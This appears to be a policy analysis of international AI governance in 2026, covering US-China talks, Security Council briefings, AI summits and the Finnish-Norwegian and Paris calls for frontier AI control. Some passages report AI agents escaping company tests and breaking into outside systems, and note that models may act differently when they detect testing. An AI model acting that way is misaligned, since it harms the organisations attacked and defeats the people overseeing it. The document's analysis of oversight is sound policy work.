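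Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that confidence in the US lead gives Trump more room to approve the talks, though Chan considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Trump's objection also goes beyond his rivalry with Xi, since his government opposes any global body to govern AI. Smaller states have had to issue their own declarations.

China says publicly that rivalry makes cooperation more necessary. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries compete in AI but have "even more reasons to cooperate", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). The foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI and calls the talks with Washington an important pathway to that. This position suits China because it is behind in AI, faces export controls, and can expect more sympathy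 for its complaints about those controls at the UN than from Bessent.

But Chinese concern about loss of control doesn't seem to be only for foreign audiences. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

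Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn which ideas the leadership approves of, so the essay makes it safer for a Chinese ministry to propose work on loss of control. But the essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and China is still racing to build better models and its own chips. Xi's published remarks to Trump that month were also much milder. He called for human control but didn't mention survival. If He Lifeng's team raises the essay's concerns at the next session, it will be speaking to a Treasury Secretary who has already named uncontrollable agents as a subject.

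## The Security Council

Only the UN Security Council can impose legal duties on all 193 UN members, including those that had no say in the decision. It is the most powerful forum in which a diplomat could raise an existential risk. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, so it can do very little about a danger that any one of them would rather handle alone.

### How a subject reaches the Council

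The presidency rotates monthly among the 15 members in English alphabetical order. The president draws up the month's programme and usually keeps a day or two for a subject its government cares about. Its diplomats circulate a note with questions for the other members, choose the outside speakers and often bring in their foreign minister to chair. France's turn came in September 2026, when ministers were already in New York for the General Assembly.

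Other members can oppose a meeting, but the agenda is a procedural matter, so it needs nine votes and no member can veto it. Council presidents usually avoid a vote by using a standing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", which is broad enough to cover almost any topic. Britain, the United States, South Korea and France used it for meetings on AI.

At a briefing, invited experts speak and the Council's members respond. In an open debate, other UN members can speak too. Council members also meet informally, as they did on 2 September 2026 for a dialogue on practical uses of AI.

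A meeting alone produces only a record of what people said. A presidential statement is an agreed text that the president issues for the whole Council, so any of the 15 members can block it. A resolution needs nine votes and no veto, and can be legally binding. A statement is weaker but can be harder to get, because an elected member acting alone can block a statement but not a resolution. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) describes tense talks that September over a presidential statement on terrorism, the first in five years. Members disagreed partly over new language on technology, although all of them oppose terrorist use of AI.

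### Does "peace and security" cover a danger to humanity?

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Council determines whether a "threat to the peace" exists. Such a finding lets it use its strongest powers, including sanctions and military force. In 2017, the Global Priorities Project considered it debatable whether this remit covers existential risk as a whole. On a narrow reading, peace means the absence of armed conflict, so the Council could act on nuclear war but not on a super-eruption. On a broader reading, anything that could destroy every state threatens their security.

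The Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and no court routinely reviews the Council's findings. In January 1992 its members agreed that instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields could threaten peace. Since then, what counts as a threat has depended in practice on what the members, above all the permanent five, have been willing to call one.

The Security Council's response to Ebola is the best precedent for the broad reading. By September 2014 the virus had killed more than 2,500 people in West Africa, and the worst-hit countries had asked for help. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2177, finding that the "unprecedented extent" of the outbreak was a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states co-sponsored the resolution, which called on governments to lift travel restrictions and send medical teams and supplies. The next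 day, the General Assembly backed the UN's first emergency health mission.

So a threat to the peace doesn't have to be military or even caused by people. But the Council still reasoned in terms of ordinary security. Members feared that the Ebola epidemic would cause unrest and undo peacebuilding in Liberia and Sierra Leone, and they didn't claim that it endangered humanity. COVID-19 killed people in nearly every country, but the Council took more than three months to adopt a resolution because the United States and China were arguing over whether to mention the World Health Organization. Although COVID-19 was a far larger disaster than Ebola, the Council responded more slowly and made a weaker finding, that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" peace and security.

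The Council has found climate change harder to deal with. Britain organised its first debate on the subject in April 2007. Pacific island countries compared themselves to nations threatened by guns and bombs, while China said the Council lacked the expertise and broad membership to deal with the subject. The G77 complained that the Council was encroaching on other UN bodies. In 2011 Germany got a presidential statement that climate change might aggravate existing threats in the long run, and a 2017 resolution recognised its effects on stability around Lake Chad.

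Ireland and Niger then tried to make the subject a regular part of the Council's work. Their draft resolution asked the Secretary-General to include climate risks in conflict prevention and to report on them within two years. It had 113 co-sponsors and required no cuts in emissions. On 13 December 2021 it received 12 votes in favour, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, and China abstained.

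Russia argued that the draft would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one. India said climate policy belonged in the UN climate talks, where every country takes part. China wanted the Council to look at particular countries instead of the climate in general. India's objection is the strongest, because poor countries that did little to cause warming had good reason not to want 15 states, five of them with vetoes, deciding what to do about it.

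These cases suggest that the Council's mandate is as broad as the permanent members want it to be. They accepted a broad definition of a threat when people were already dying in identifiable countries and the remedy required little of the Council's members. Extinction risk fits that pattern poorly, because the Council would have to act before the disaster.

### Four meetings on AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, one of the briefers, said that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and the long term. China's delegate said the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the American delegate warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia doubted that anyone knew enough about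 the risks to treat AI as a threat to global stability.

| Date | Chair | Briefers | Main risks named | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | James Cleverly, British foreign secretary | António Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Zeng Yi | Disinformation, repression, loss of control, extinction | No agreed text |
| 19 December 2024 | Antony Blinken, US secretary of state | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford | Military decisions left to algorithms; technology moving faster than rules | No agreed text |
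| 24 September 2025 | Lee Jae Myung, South Korean president | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio; computer scientist Yejin Choi | Autonomous weapons, cyberattacks, concentrated power, an existential threat from misuse | No agreed text |
| 23 September 2026 | Jean-Noël Barrot, French foreign minister | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face | Loss of control, biological weapons, cyberattacks, concentrated power | No agreed text |

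At the 2024 meeting, Guterres asked the Council to help establish international guardrails without delay, according to UN Geneva's *Humanity’s fate can’t be left to algorithms, UN chief tells Security Council* (2024). The meeting was the main event of the United States' Council presidency that month. Nine months later, with Trump back in office, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* records a split at the 2025 debate between governments that wanted central governance and those that preferred national rules.

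South Korea had also invited members to consider what the Council itself should do about AI, but they didn't agree on an answer. On 31 December 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) published a joint statement on AI and security, which does not represent the Council's position. Pytlak discusses the statement in *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

### The briefings of 23 September 2026

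The Security Council's first three meetings on AI covered a wide range of the technology's risks and benefits. France then chose a narrower subject for a meeting that the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the Council's first specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control.

France argued that AI falls within the Council's mandate because it can be misused to spread expertise in cyber, biological and chemical weapons, all familiar security subjects. A European diplomat made a more direct argument about control, telling Reuters that the issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" and asking whether algorithms interacting with each other could one day start a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*. Both arguments tie AI to weapons or armed conflict,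 as the Ebola resolution tied a virus to unrest, so neither depends on the larger claim that a danger to humanity is enough to bring an issue within the Council's mandate.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for the most extensive safeguards. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* names three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted developers to show independent experts that a system is safe before training it and again before releasing it. Companies would need a licence and liability insurance, and would have to report every security incident using a shared definition.

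He also rejected the companies' main excuse, that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, though he added that nobody should count on them to do it. He is right that companies choose to race, but one company may achieve little by slowing down if its rivals carry on. That is a reason to want rules for all of them, which he had come to the Council to argue for.

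Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Altman told the members "we could lose control of the future to AI". His other main fear was that one person, company or country would use the best models to impose its view of the world on everyone else. He said OpenAI had slowed its development over safety concerns. He wanted governments to set standards for measuring capabilities, judging safeguards and reporting incidents, because "labs in San Francisco alone" should not make the most important decisions.

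Amodei named misuse and loss of control as the two risks serious enough to concern the Council, not only ministries of economics or technology. He thought badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole. He expected that if recent progress continued, the equivalent of a "country of geniuses" would exist in data centres within a year or two, perhaps sooner.

His requests were more modest than his warning. dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026) lists three of them:

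- "narrow" agreements that every UN member could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons
- evaluation methods that keep up with the technology
- common global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control

Delangue had the most direct experience, since OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of his company, Hugging Face, that summer. He agreed that companies need stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he thought the biggest risk was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He said Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He also warned that "fear-based narratives", with science-fiction images and language that makes software sound human, lead to bad decisions.

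Delangue runs a platform for sharing open models, so he has a commercial reason to prefer wide access. His example still shows that a safety restriction can get in the way of a defender. It is weaker evidence against Bengio's fear, because the agents did escape their tests and attack another company, as he had worried. Delangue's successful defence doesn't show whether the next target will manage as well.

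### How the governments answered

Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said countries should organise AI as they had once organised the atom. According to Xinhua, he wanted AI's capabilities to advance no faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and he wanted common rules to be written within the UN. The comparison is less encouraging than he made it sound. In 1946 the commission that considered the Baruch Plan reported to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and governments did not found the International Atomic Energy Agency until 1957.

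The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies' warnings were right, so "we cannot ignore them". He planned to test frontier models rigorously, let governments see inside the companies and prepare for accidents and misuse. FCDO's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows that he intended to pursue a single set of global principles and standards through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, so even a government that agreed with the briefers planned to do this work outside the Security Council.

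Kratsios opposed both a pause and any new global structure. He repeated Trump's statement that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said talks in the Council and elsewhere must not "drift towards global governance". He thought elected legislatures should make the rules and international bodies should help countries share good practice and build expertise. He said Washington already worked with the leading laboratories to test new models.

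He also argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. That's a fair warning against rushed rules, but seven months earlier his government had voted against the members of the UN panel meant to supply some of that understanding. A bigger gap in his case for national rules is that Australia's parliament, for example, can't easily regulate how a company in California tests its models. While the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and reached non-public files.

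China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said people must keep the final say over military AI, and that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, he accuses "certain major Powers" of protecting their lead through monopoly, an accusation plainly aimed at American export controls.

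Fu called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI and for developing countries to have a greater say. That points more towards the General Assembly, where every country votes, than towards the Council. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China had proposed.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that humans must control AI, but said each state should set its own controls and that international talks should be among governments and work by consensus. This put Russia closer to the United States than to France. A binding resolution to set up international controls would therefore probably face two vetoes, compared with one for the climate draft.

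### A narrow ban on AI-made biological weapons

Amodei's proposal is the most realistic one for the Council, because no government defends using AI to make biological weapons. The difficulty is that these weapons are already illegal. The Biological Weapons Convention bans them whatever tools are used to make them, and Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in 2004, requires every state to have laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring them.

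Resolution 1540 is a better precedent for action on catastrophic risk than the Council's work on Ebola or climate change. It imposed general, permanent duties on all states to prevent an attack that hadn't happened. Some governments complained that 15 countries were legislating for the rest. But the permanent members all wanted it, because terrorists with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would threaten each of them and the resolution did not restrict their own arsenals.

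A new resolution would add to existing law if it said what those duties mean for AI. For example, it could require states to make developers test whether a model helps people build pathogens, and restrict any model that does. Governments could enforce this through their own laws, without the global regulator that Kratsios opposed. But it would need common testing standards, which Washington might still oppose, and China, which promotes open-source AI, might dislike a rule that makes it harder to publish models.

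It also wouldn't cover loss of control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't making weapons, and no terrorist was directing them. Agreement on testing for one danger could plausibly make it easier to test for another, but the Council hasn't yet reached that first agreement.

### What a debate without a decision can achieve

Governments were already paying attention to AI by then. It came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five speeches four years earlier. At the Council meeting, company heads asked for outside controls in front of the governments that would have to impose them. Miliband immediately took this up, saying that the companies had committed to giving governments more visibility and that both sides should follow through. Supporters of a treaty also learned from the meeting which objections they would have to answer.

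All four AI meetings still count only as mentions, because each depended on a Council president who wanted it and none created a duty to return to the subject. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published two weeks before the French meeting, concludes that the permanent members don't agree enough to create a dedicated body or agenda item. It recommends regular briefings and better use of existing experts instead. It also recommends that the Council work out how AI relates to the "threats to the peace" in Article 39.

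The last suggestion is the most useful for existential risk. If AI agents disabled hospitals or power grids in several countries, the Council could meet within hours, but its members would first argue about whether this was an attack, an accident or a matter for the police. The company responsible might well be American or Chinese, so a permanent member could be protecting its own industry, a problem that didn't arise with Ebola. Agreeing beforehand on which events the Council should treat as threats would leave less to argue about, though it wouldn't remove the veto.

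The Council's next debates returned to broader subjects. In October, Fu mentioned the danger of losing control of autonomous systems during a discussion of security at sea. On 24 November, the Council held an open debate on resolving conflicts during rapid technological change. Fu said there that AI could escalate wars, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Guterres named three main risks that day: military use, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" over AI, driven by commerce and rivalry. He did not include loss of control, which Bengio and the company heads had warned the Council about two months earlier. Guterres also said that AI's demand for energy, water and minerals was creating new tensions within communities and between countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action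 on autonomous weapons*.

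## AI summits and leaders' declarations

Any president or prime minister who wants to raise a risk can invite other governments to a summit, or ask them to sign a short statement, without going through the Security Council or any other standing body. Officials usually negotiate the text beforehand, and each government then decides whether to sign. A government that refuses can't stop the others from publishing the statement.

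A summit declaration creates no legal duty, and no permanent staff check whether the signatories keep their promises. The next host may also prefer a different subject, which is roughly what happened to the AI summits after 2023.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". According to the UK government, they agreed that substantial risks could come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control". That is a mild phrase for loss of control, but the United States and China both signed the declaration. A Chinese vice-minister attended and promised more dialogue on AI safety, according to BusinessLive's *US, China and scores of governments sign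 AI safety Bletchley declaration* (2023).

The governments declared that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, according to the text reprinted in IT-Online's *World leaders agree to drive responsible AI* (2023). The governments promised to identify and study the risks they shared and to develop their own policies.

In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU were more specific, writing that severe risks could arise if a model could "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also promised to work on thresholds beyond which a model would pose severe risks unless its developer added safeguards. A smaller group of leaders set up a network of national AI safety institutes to share information about models and monitor safety incidents, according to the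 UK government. Sixteen companies also made safety pledges. China took part in the ministers' meeting but didn't sign their statement, so the more precise wording on loss of control lacked the support of one of the two countries that mattered most.

France broadened the agenda at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris* reports that 61 signatories, including China and India, backed a declaration in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The signatories wanted to keep a few companies from dominating the market and to make AI sustainable for people and the planet. They didn't repeat earlier warnings about catastrophic harm or loss of control.

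The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and didn't deal seriously enough with national security.

India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and focused it on access to AI and its use in development. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the declaration. The declaration covered safety mainly through a general wish for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI and a set of voluntary initiatives.

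| Summit | Wording on severe harm | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm"; "issues of control" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | "Severe risks" from models that evade human oversight | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement, without China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Nothing on catastrophe or loss of control | 61 signatories, without the United States or Britain |
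| New Delhi, February 2026 | General language on secure and trustworthy AI | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

The list of supporters grew while the warnings shrank. I'd be wary of reading this as a sign that governments had stopped worrying.

As hosts, France wanted investment and India wanted wider access. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris. But a host who wants everyone to sign has to remove whatever any important guest dislikes. The promised work on thresholds never produced one that governments agreed on. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

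### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland and Norway settled on a text before looking for leaders to sign it, whereas a summit host gathers the leaders first. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited some of them by text message. Canada's Mark Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in" (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

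Støre and President Alexander Stubb of Finland launched the call on 21 September 2026, the day the UN's scientific panel published its brief on loss of control. Finland's foreign ministry had paid for the 2017 study of existential risk. In the summer of 2026, AI agents had escaped company tests and broken into other organisations' systems. Several heads of AI companies then called for slower development, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

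The full text is in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The leaders make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
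3. UN members should build on existing arrangements and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders address their first demand, for mandatory testing, to companies. But only governments can make testing mandatory for every company, and the signatories don't promise to pass a law requiring it.

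They describe the danger as "serious risks to safety and security", which is milder than the language of Bletchley, and mention neither catastrophe nor extinction. The Finnish press release from Stubb's office, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), is blunter. It cites Secretary-General António Guterres's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. Guterres was using the term loosely, since inequality can do enormous harm without threatening extinction.

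News reports disagree about how many countries signed. Aguirre counted 22, while *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists 21 and the European Commission. The list on the Finnish president's website has 22 names from 20 countries, because both Stubb and his prime minister signed for Finland and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The foreign ministers of Bahrain, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates signed for their countries. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Spain, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Kazakhstan and Singapore.

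France isn't on the list, although President Emmanuel Macron had discussed AI regulation with Carney shortly before. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) also names the United States, China, Britain, Japan and India as missing. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that France and Britain may have preferred to lead their own initiatives. Consistent with this, France chaired a Security Council meeting on AI two days later, and Britain began promoting its G20 presidency as the place for an agreement.

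### What the proposed institution would do

The third demand goes furthest, but it commits UN members only to explore the idea. Hindustan Times (2026) points out that the leaders did not set thresholds or create an agency or a global testing system.

A threshold based on computing power would be fairly easy to measure, but developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. Basing the threshold on what a model can do would match the risk more closely, but a capable model may behave differently if it detects a test.

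The leaders also don't explain what states should do once they meet. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reprints a Norwegian summary from the news agency NTB, in which the institution would summon states that cross the limits. In the English text, the institution would bring states together when an AI system crosses a limit. The first would be something like a disciplinary hearing, while the second could be an emergency meeting where no state is accused of anything. Governments are much more likely to accept the second.

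Støre compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, according to Anews. The IAEA writes safety standards and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it and watch it with cameras. If material is missing or a government refuses access, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council.

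The comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains "set standards" and "enable verification" well, but the politics of an AI agency are almost the reverse. The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised never to build nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open. An AI agency would be of little use unless it could inspect the leaders in AI. The United States proposed the IAEA in 1953 and helped write its statute, but it opposes an equivalent for AI.

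The IAEA helps countries with nuclear power, medicine and farming in return for inspections. The Finnish-Norwegian text contains the beginnings of a similar bargain, because its second demand would give every region access to expertise and evaluation. That may help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed.

Carney has suggested a different model, a global "technology stability" body that would help set norms and constraints. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. That board isn't based on a treaty and can't compel anyone. Its members agree on standards for banks and then write them into their own laws. Governments could set up a similar body for AI much faster than an inspectorate, but it would work only where a country with frontier developers wanted to apply the standards.

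### Singapore's proposal for a framework convention

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, went further, telling the General Assembly that governments must explore all options, including "a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. He also thought AI might need an institution to set technical standards, and gave the IAEA and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, likewise asked for a common legal framework.

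Balakrishnan named loss of control as one of three main risks, along with the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction and severe political and economic disruption. But he opposed a halt, arguing that "the genie is already out of the bottle" and that superpower rivalry and the money at stake made it too late to stop.

At the Asia Society in New York, he went beyond what governments can achieve and addressed what they should want. According to IANS, he said he didn't believe in halting AI development or even in "just putting the brakes on". He compared AI to a fast car, which needs a powerful engine but also good brakes, seat belts and shared traffic rules. Singapore doesn't expect to build frontier models but wants to use them widely, so a halt would deprive it of benefits it hopes to get from other countries' work.

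The first argument is reasonable, but it also counts against his proposal. If rivalry and money make a pause impossible, they will also make it hard to agree on strict safeguards. The second conflicts with his remark that anyone claiming absolute control of an AI's kill switch "is fooling you", because a driver who doesn't trust the brakes would normally slow down until someone had fixed them.

A framework convention does suit a subject on which governments agree about the problem but not the remedy. Negotiators of the UN climate convention of 1992 fixed the following:

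- an objective: to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would cause "dangerous" human interference with the climate
- principles, including that rich countries should act first
- a duty to report emissions
- a secretariat, scientific and technical advisory bodies, and a regular conference of the parties

The governments that adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 postponed nearly everything that would have cost money. The convention doesn't define a dangerous level of warming or set a binding limit on any country's emissions. Governments agreed on the first binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which didn't take effect until 2005 and which the United States never ratified. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1992. In January 2026, President Trump ordered the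 United States to leave the convention.

The parties also postponed their voting rules and have never agreed on them. They therefore take most decisions by consensus, which lets an oil exporter hold up a decision that nearly everyone else supports. Anyone drafting an AI convention should settle the voting rules at the start.

Governments can move quickly from a framework convention to a protocol. They adopted a framework for protecting the ozone layer in 1985 and a protocol limiting the chemicals that damage it in 1987. A few companies made most of those chemicals, and they expected substitutes to become available. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, which would make a protocol easier to apply. But nobody has a safer substitute for a frontier model that would earn its developer as much money.

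An AI convention could start by defining "frontier model" and "serious incident", creating a duty to report incidents, and setting up a yearly conference. It could leave thresholds, testing methods and penalties to later protocols. The convention would be useful even without American membership, because governments cannot compare incidents until companies report them somewhere. But if the protocols took as long as the Kyoto Protocol did, the models they covered would be many generations out of date.

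### Too slow, too weak or too much

AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, considers treaty talks a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told a news agency, in a report carried by cash.ch, that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks governments are losing control of companies, not of a technology. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing European rules and laws against computer intrusion, and to hold developers liable. He says the recklessness would soon end if the penalties were prison for executives or fines in the billions.

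This criticism applies with particular force to von der Leyen, who doesn't need a UN institution to act. The European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act since August 2026. Most of the other signatories have no such law and no large AI company within reach of their courts. Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, gave a similar reason when a radio interviewer asked what a call would change, saying there was no alternative to diplomacy and cooperation when a few companies in a few countries do the leading research, according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen.

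The two approaches are compatible, and a successful European prosecution would probably help a treaty by showing which duties a court can enforce. But punishment is of limited use against existential risk, since a court can't do much after an irreversible disaster.

Others think the leaders asked for too little. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026), Malcolm Langford, a law professor in Oslo, calls the text a promise to want to make rules, "not the rules themselves". It contains no legal obligations or sanctions. Morten Goodwin, a professor of AI at the University of Agder, says signing gives Støre no control over what an American company develops. He also wants Europe to innovate more instead of turning to regulation first. Støre accepts that international control can't succeed without the United States and China.

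The Future of Life Institute welcomed that week's appeals but wanted every country to act immediately. Aguirre, its president, listed four measures:

- licences that make companies guarantee a system is safe before they develop it and again before they release it
- liability for companies, and criminal liability for executives, when systems cause significant harm
- a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially AI that improves itself
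- a ban from the market for companies that can't meet basic safety requirements

The last of these is the best answer to Goodwin. Norway can't tell a company in San Francisco what to develop, but the signatories could together refuse to let it sell to several hundred million customers. This would deprive their own businesses of the best tools, and the company might keep developing the model for customers elsewhere, so the threat would work only if many signatories held firm.

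The countries that would have to enforce the halt didn't sign even the milder text. Balakrishnan's argument against stopping is the closest any signatory government has come to a reply. The leaders also had a practical reason for caution, since Singapore was very unlikely to sign a text that demanded a halt, and other signatories might have dropped out too.

President Trump objected that such plans go too far. On 22 September, in his last address at the opening of the General Assembly's debate, Guterres asked for the "responsible pacing" of AI. Trump spoke the same day against a "globalist scheme of control", in a speech his science adviser quoted to the Security Council. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) observes that the proposed institution sounds something like the scheme Trump had in mind.

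Trump has a point about verification, which would probably require foreign experts to examine the most valuable secrets of American companies, and a leak could help China. It is also fair to object on democratic grounds to an agency that could overrule an elected government. But the institution the leaders proposed would convene states without commanding them, and the United States could refuse to join or veto any attempt to impose it through the Security Council. Støre had heard Trump argue that beating China was all that mattered. His answer, in an interview with Zeff and colleagues, was that leaders should step forward wherever they can take responsibility.

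China, which wants the UN to lead on AI, hadn't signed either. It prefers a framework agreed by consensus, which would let it block any part it disliked.

### From signatures to meetings

Finland and Norway followed up on the call on 28 October, when they held an online meeting with leaders from 31 countries. Romania, which hadn't been among the first signatories, sent its foreign minister, Dan Neculăescu, who called AI "a core foreign policy and security issue", according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu* reports that experts from interested countries are to study how to make AI safer and discuss possible international mechanisms. If those experts meet regularly, the call will have become an ongoing process.

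By 2 November about 30 countries had signed, according to Teraz.sk's *Nórsko žiada EÚ, aby sa sústredila na konkrétne výsledky v oblasti AI* (2026). That is roughly ten more than at the launch, but none of the new signatories could make up for the absence of the United States and China.

Macron produced his own text a week later. On 9 November he brought together about 50 participants, some in person and most by video, including eight other heads of state or government, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and executives from seven AI companies. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes the promises, which are considerably more detailed than those of September:

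| Who | What they promised |
|---|---|
| Governments, developers and researchers together | A common framework for evaluating models, covering cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear misuse and loss of control; a public collection of non-sensitive results; better early warning of serious incidents |
| Developers | To publish known risks, admit qualified outside evaluators, and build ways to interrupt a model's operation |
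| Governments | Confidential channels for whistleblowers, and clearer liability for large-scale harm, including across borders |

The evaluations will draw on an international network that grew out of the safety institutes' agreement in Seoul. The network has lasted even though later summit hosts dropped the language that inspired it.

The French presidency called this the first declaration to bring together company commitments in support of a coordinated international response. That is true only in a narrow sense, because sixteen companies had already made safety pledges in Seoul. The difference is that companies and governments signed the same text, which makes it easier to see what each owes the other. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

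Far fewer governments signed than attended. Al Bayan, a newspaper in Dubai, names only six: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. The United States, Britain and Japan aren't among them, although Bessent and the British and Japanese prime ministers took part. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, so three American companies accepted, at least on paper, outside evaluation under a text that their own government hadn't joined.

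Several governments now have overlapping projects on AI safety. On 12 November, British and Norwegian ministers agreed to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce each other and to share methods for testing models, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. On 1 December, Hungary's technology minister urged the EU to take a common position and start work on a global agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Hungary had earlier proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

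Britain's G20 presidency that year will probably be the hardest test. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global AI agreement, and the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Japan, none of which signed the September call at its launch. But the G20 issues joint declarations by consensus, so any of the four could insist on removing the sentences that made the Finnish-Norwegian text worth signing.

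## Why foreign ministries and states hold back

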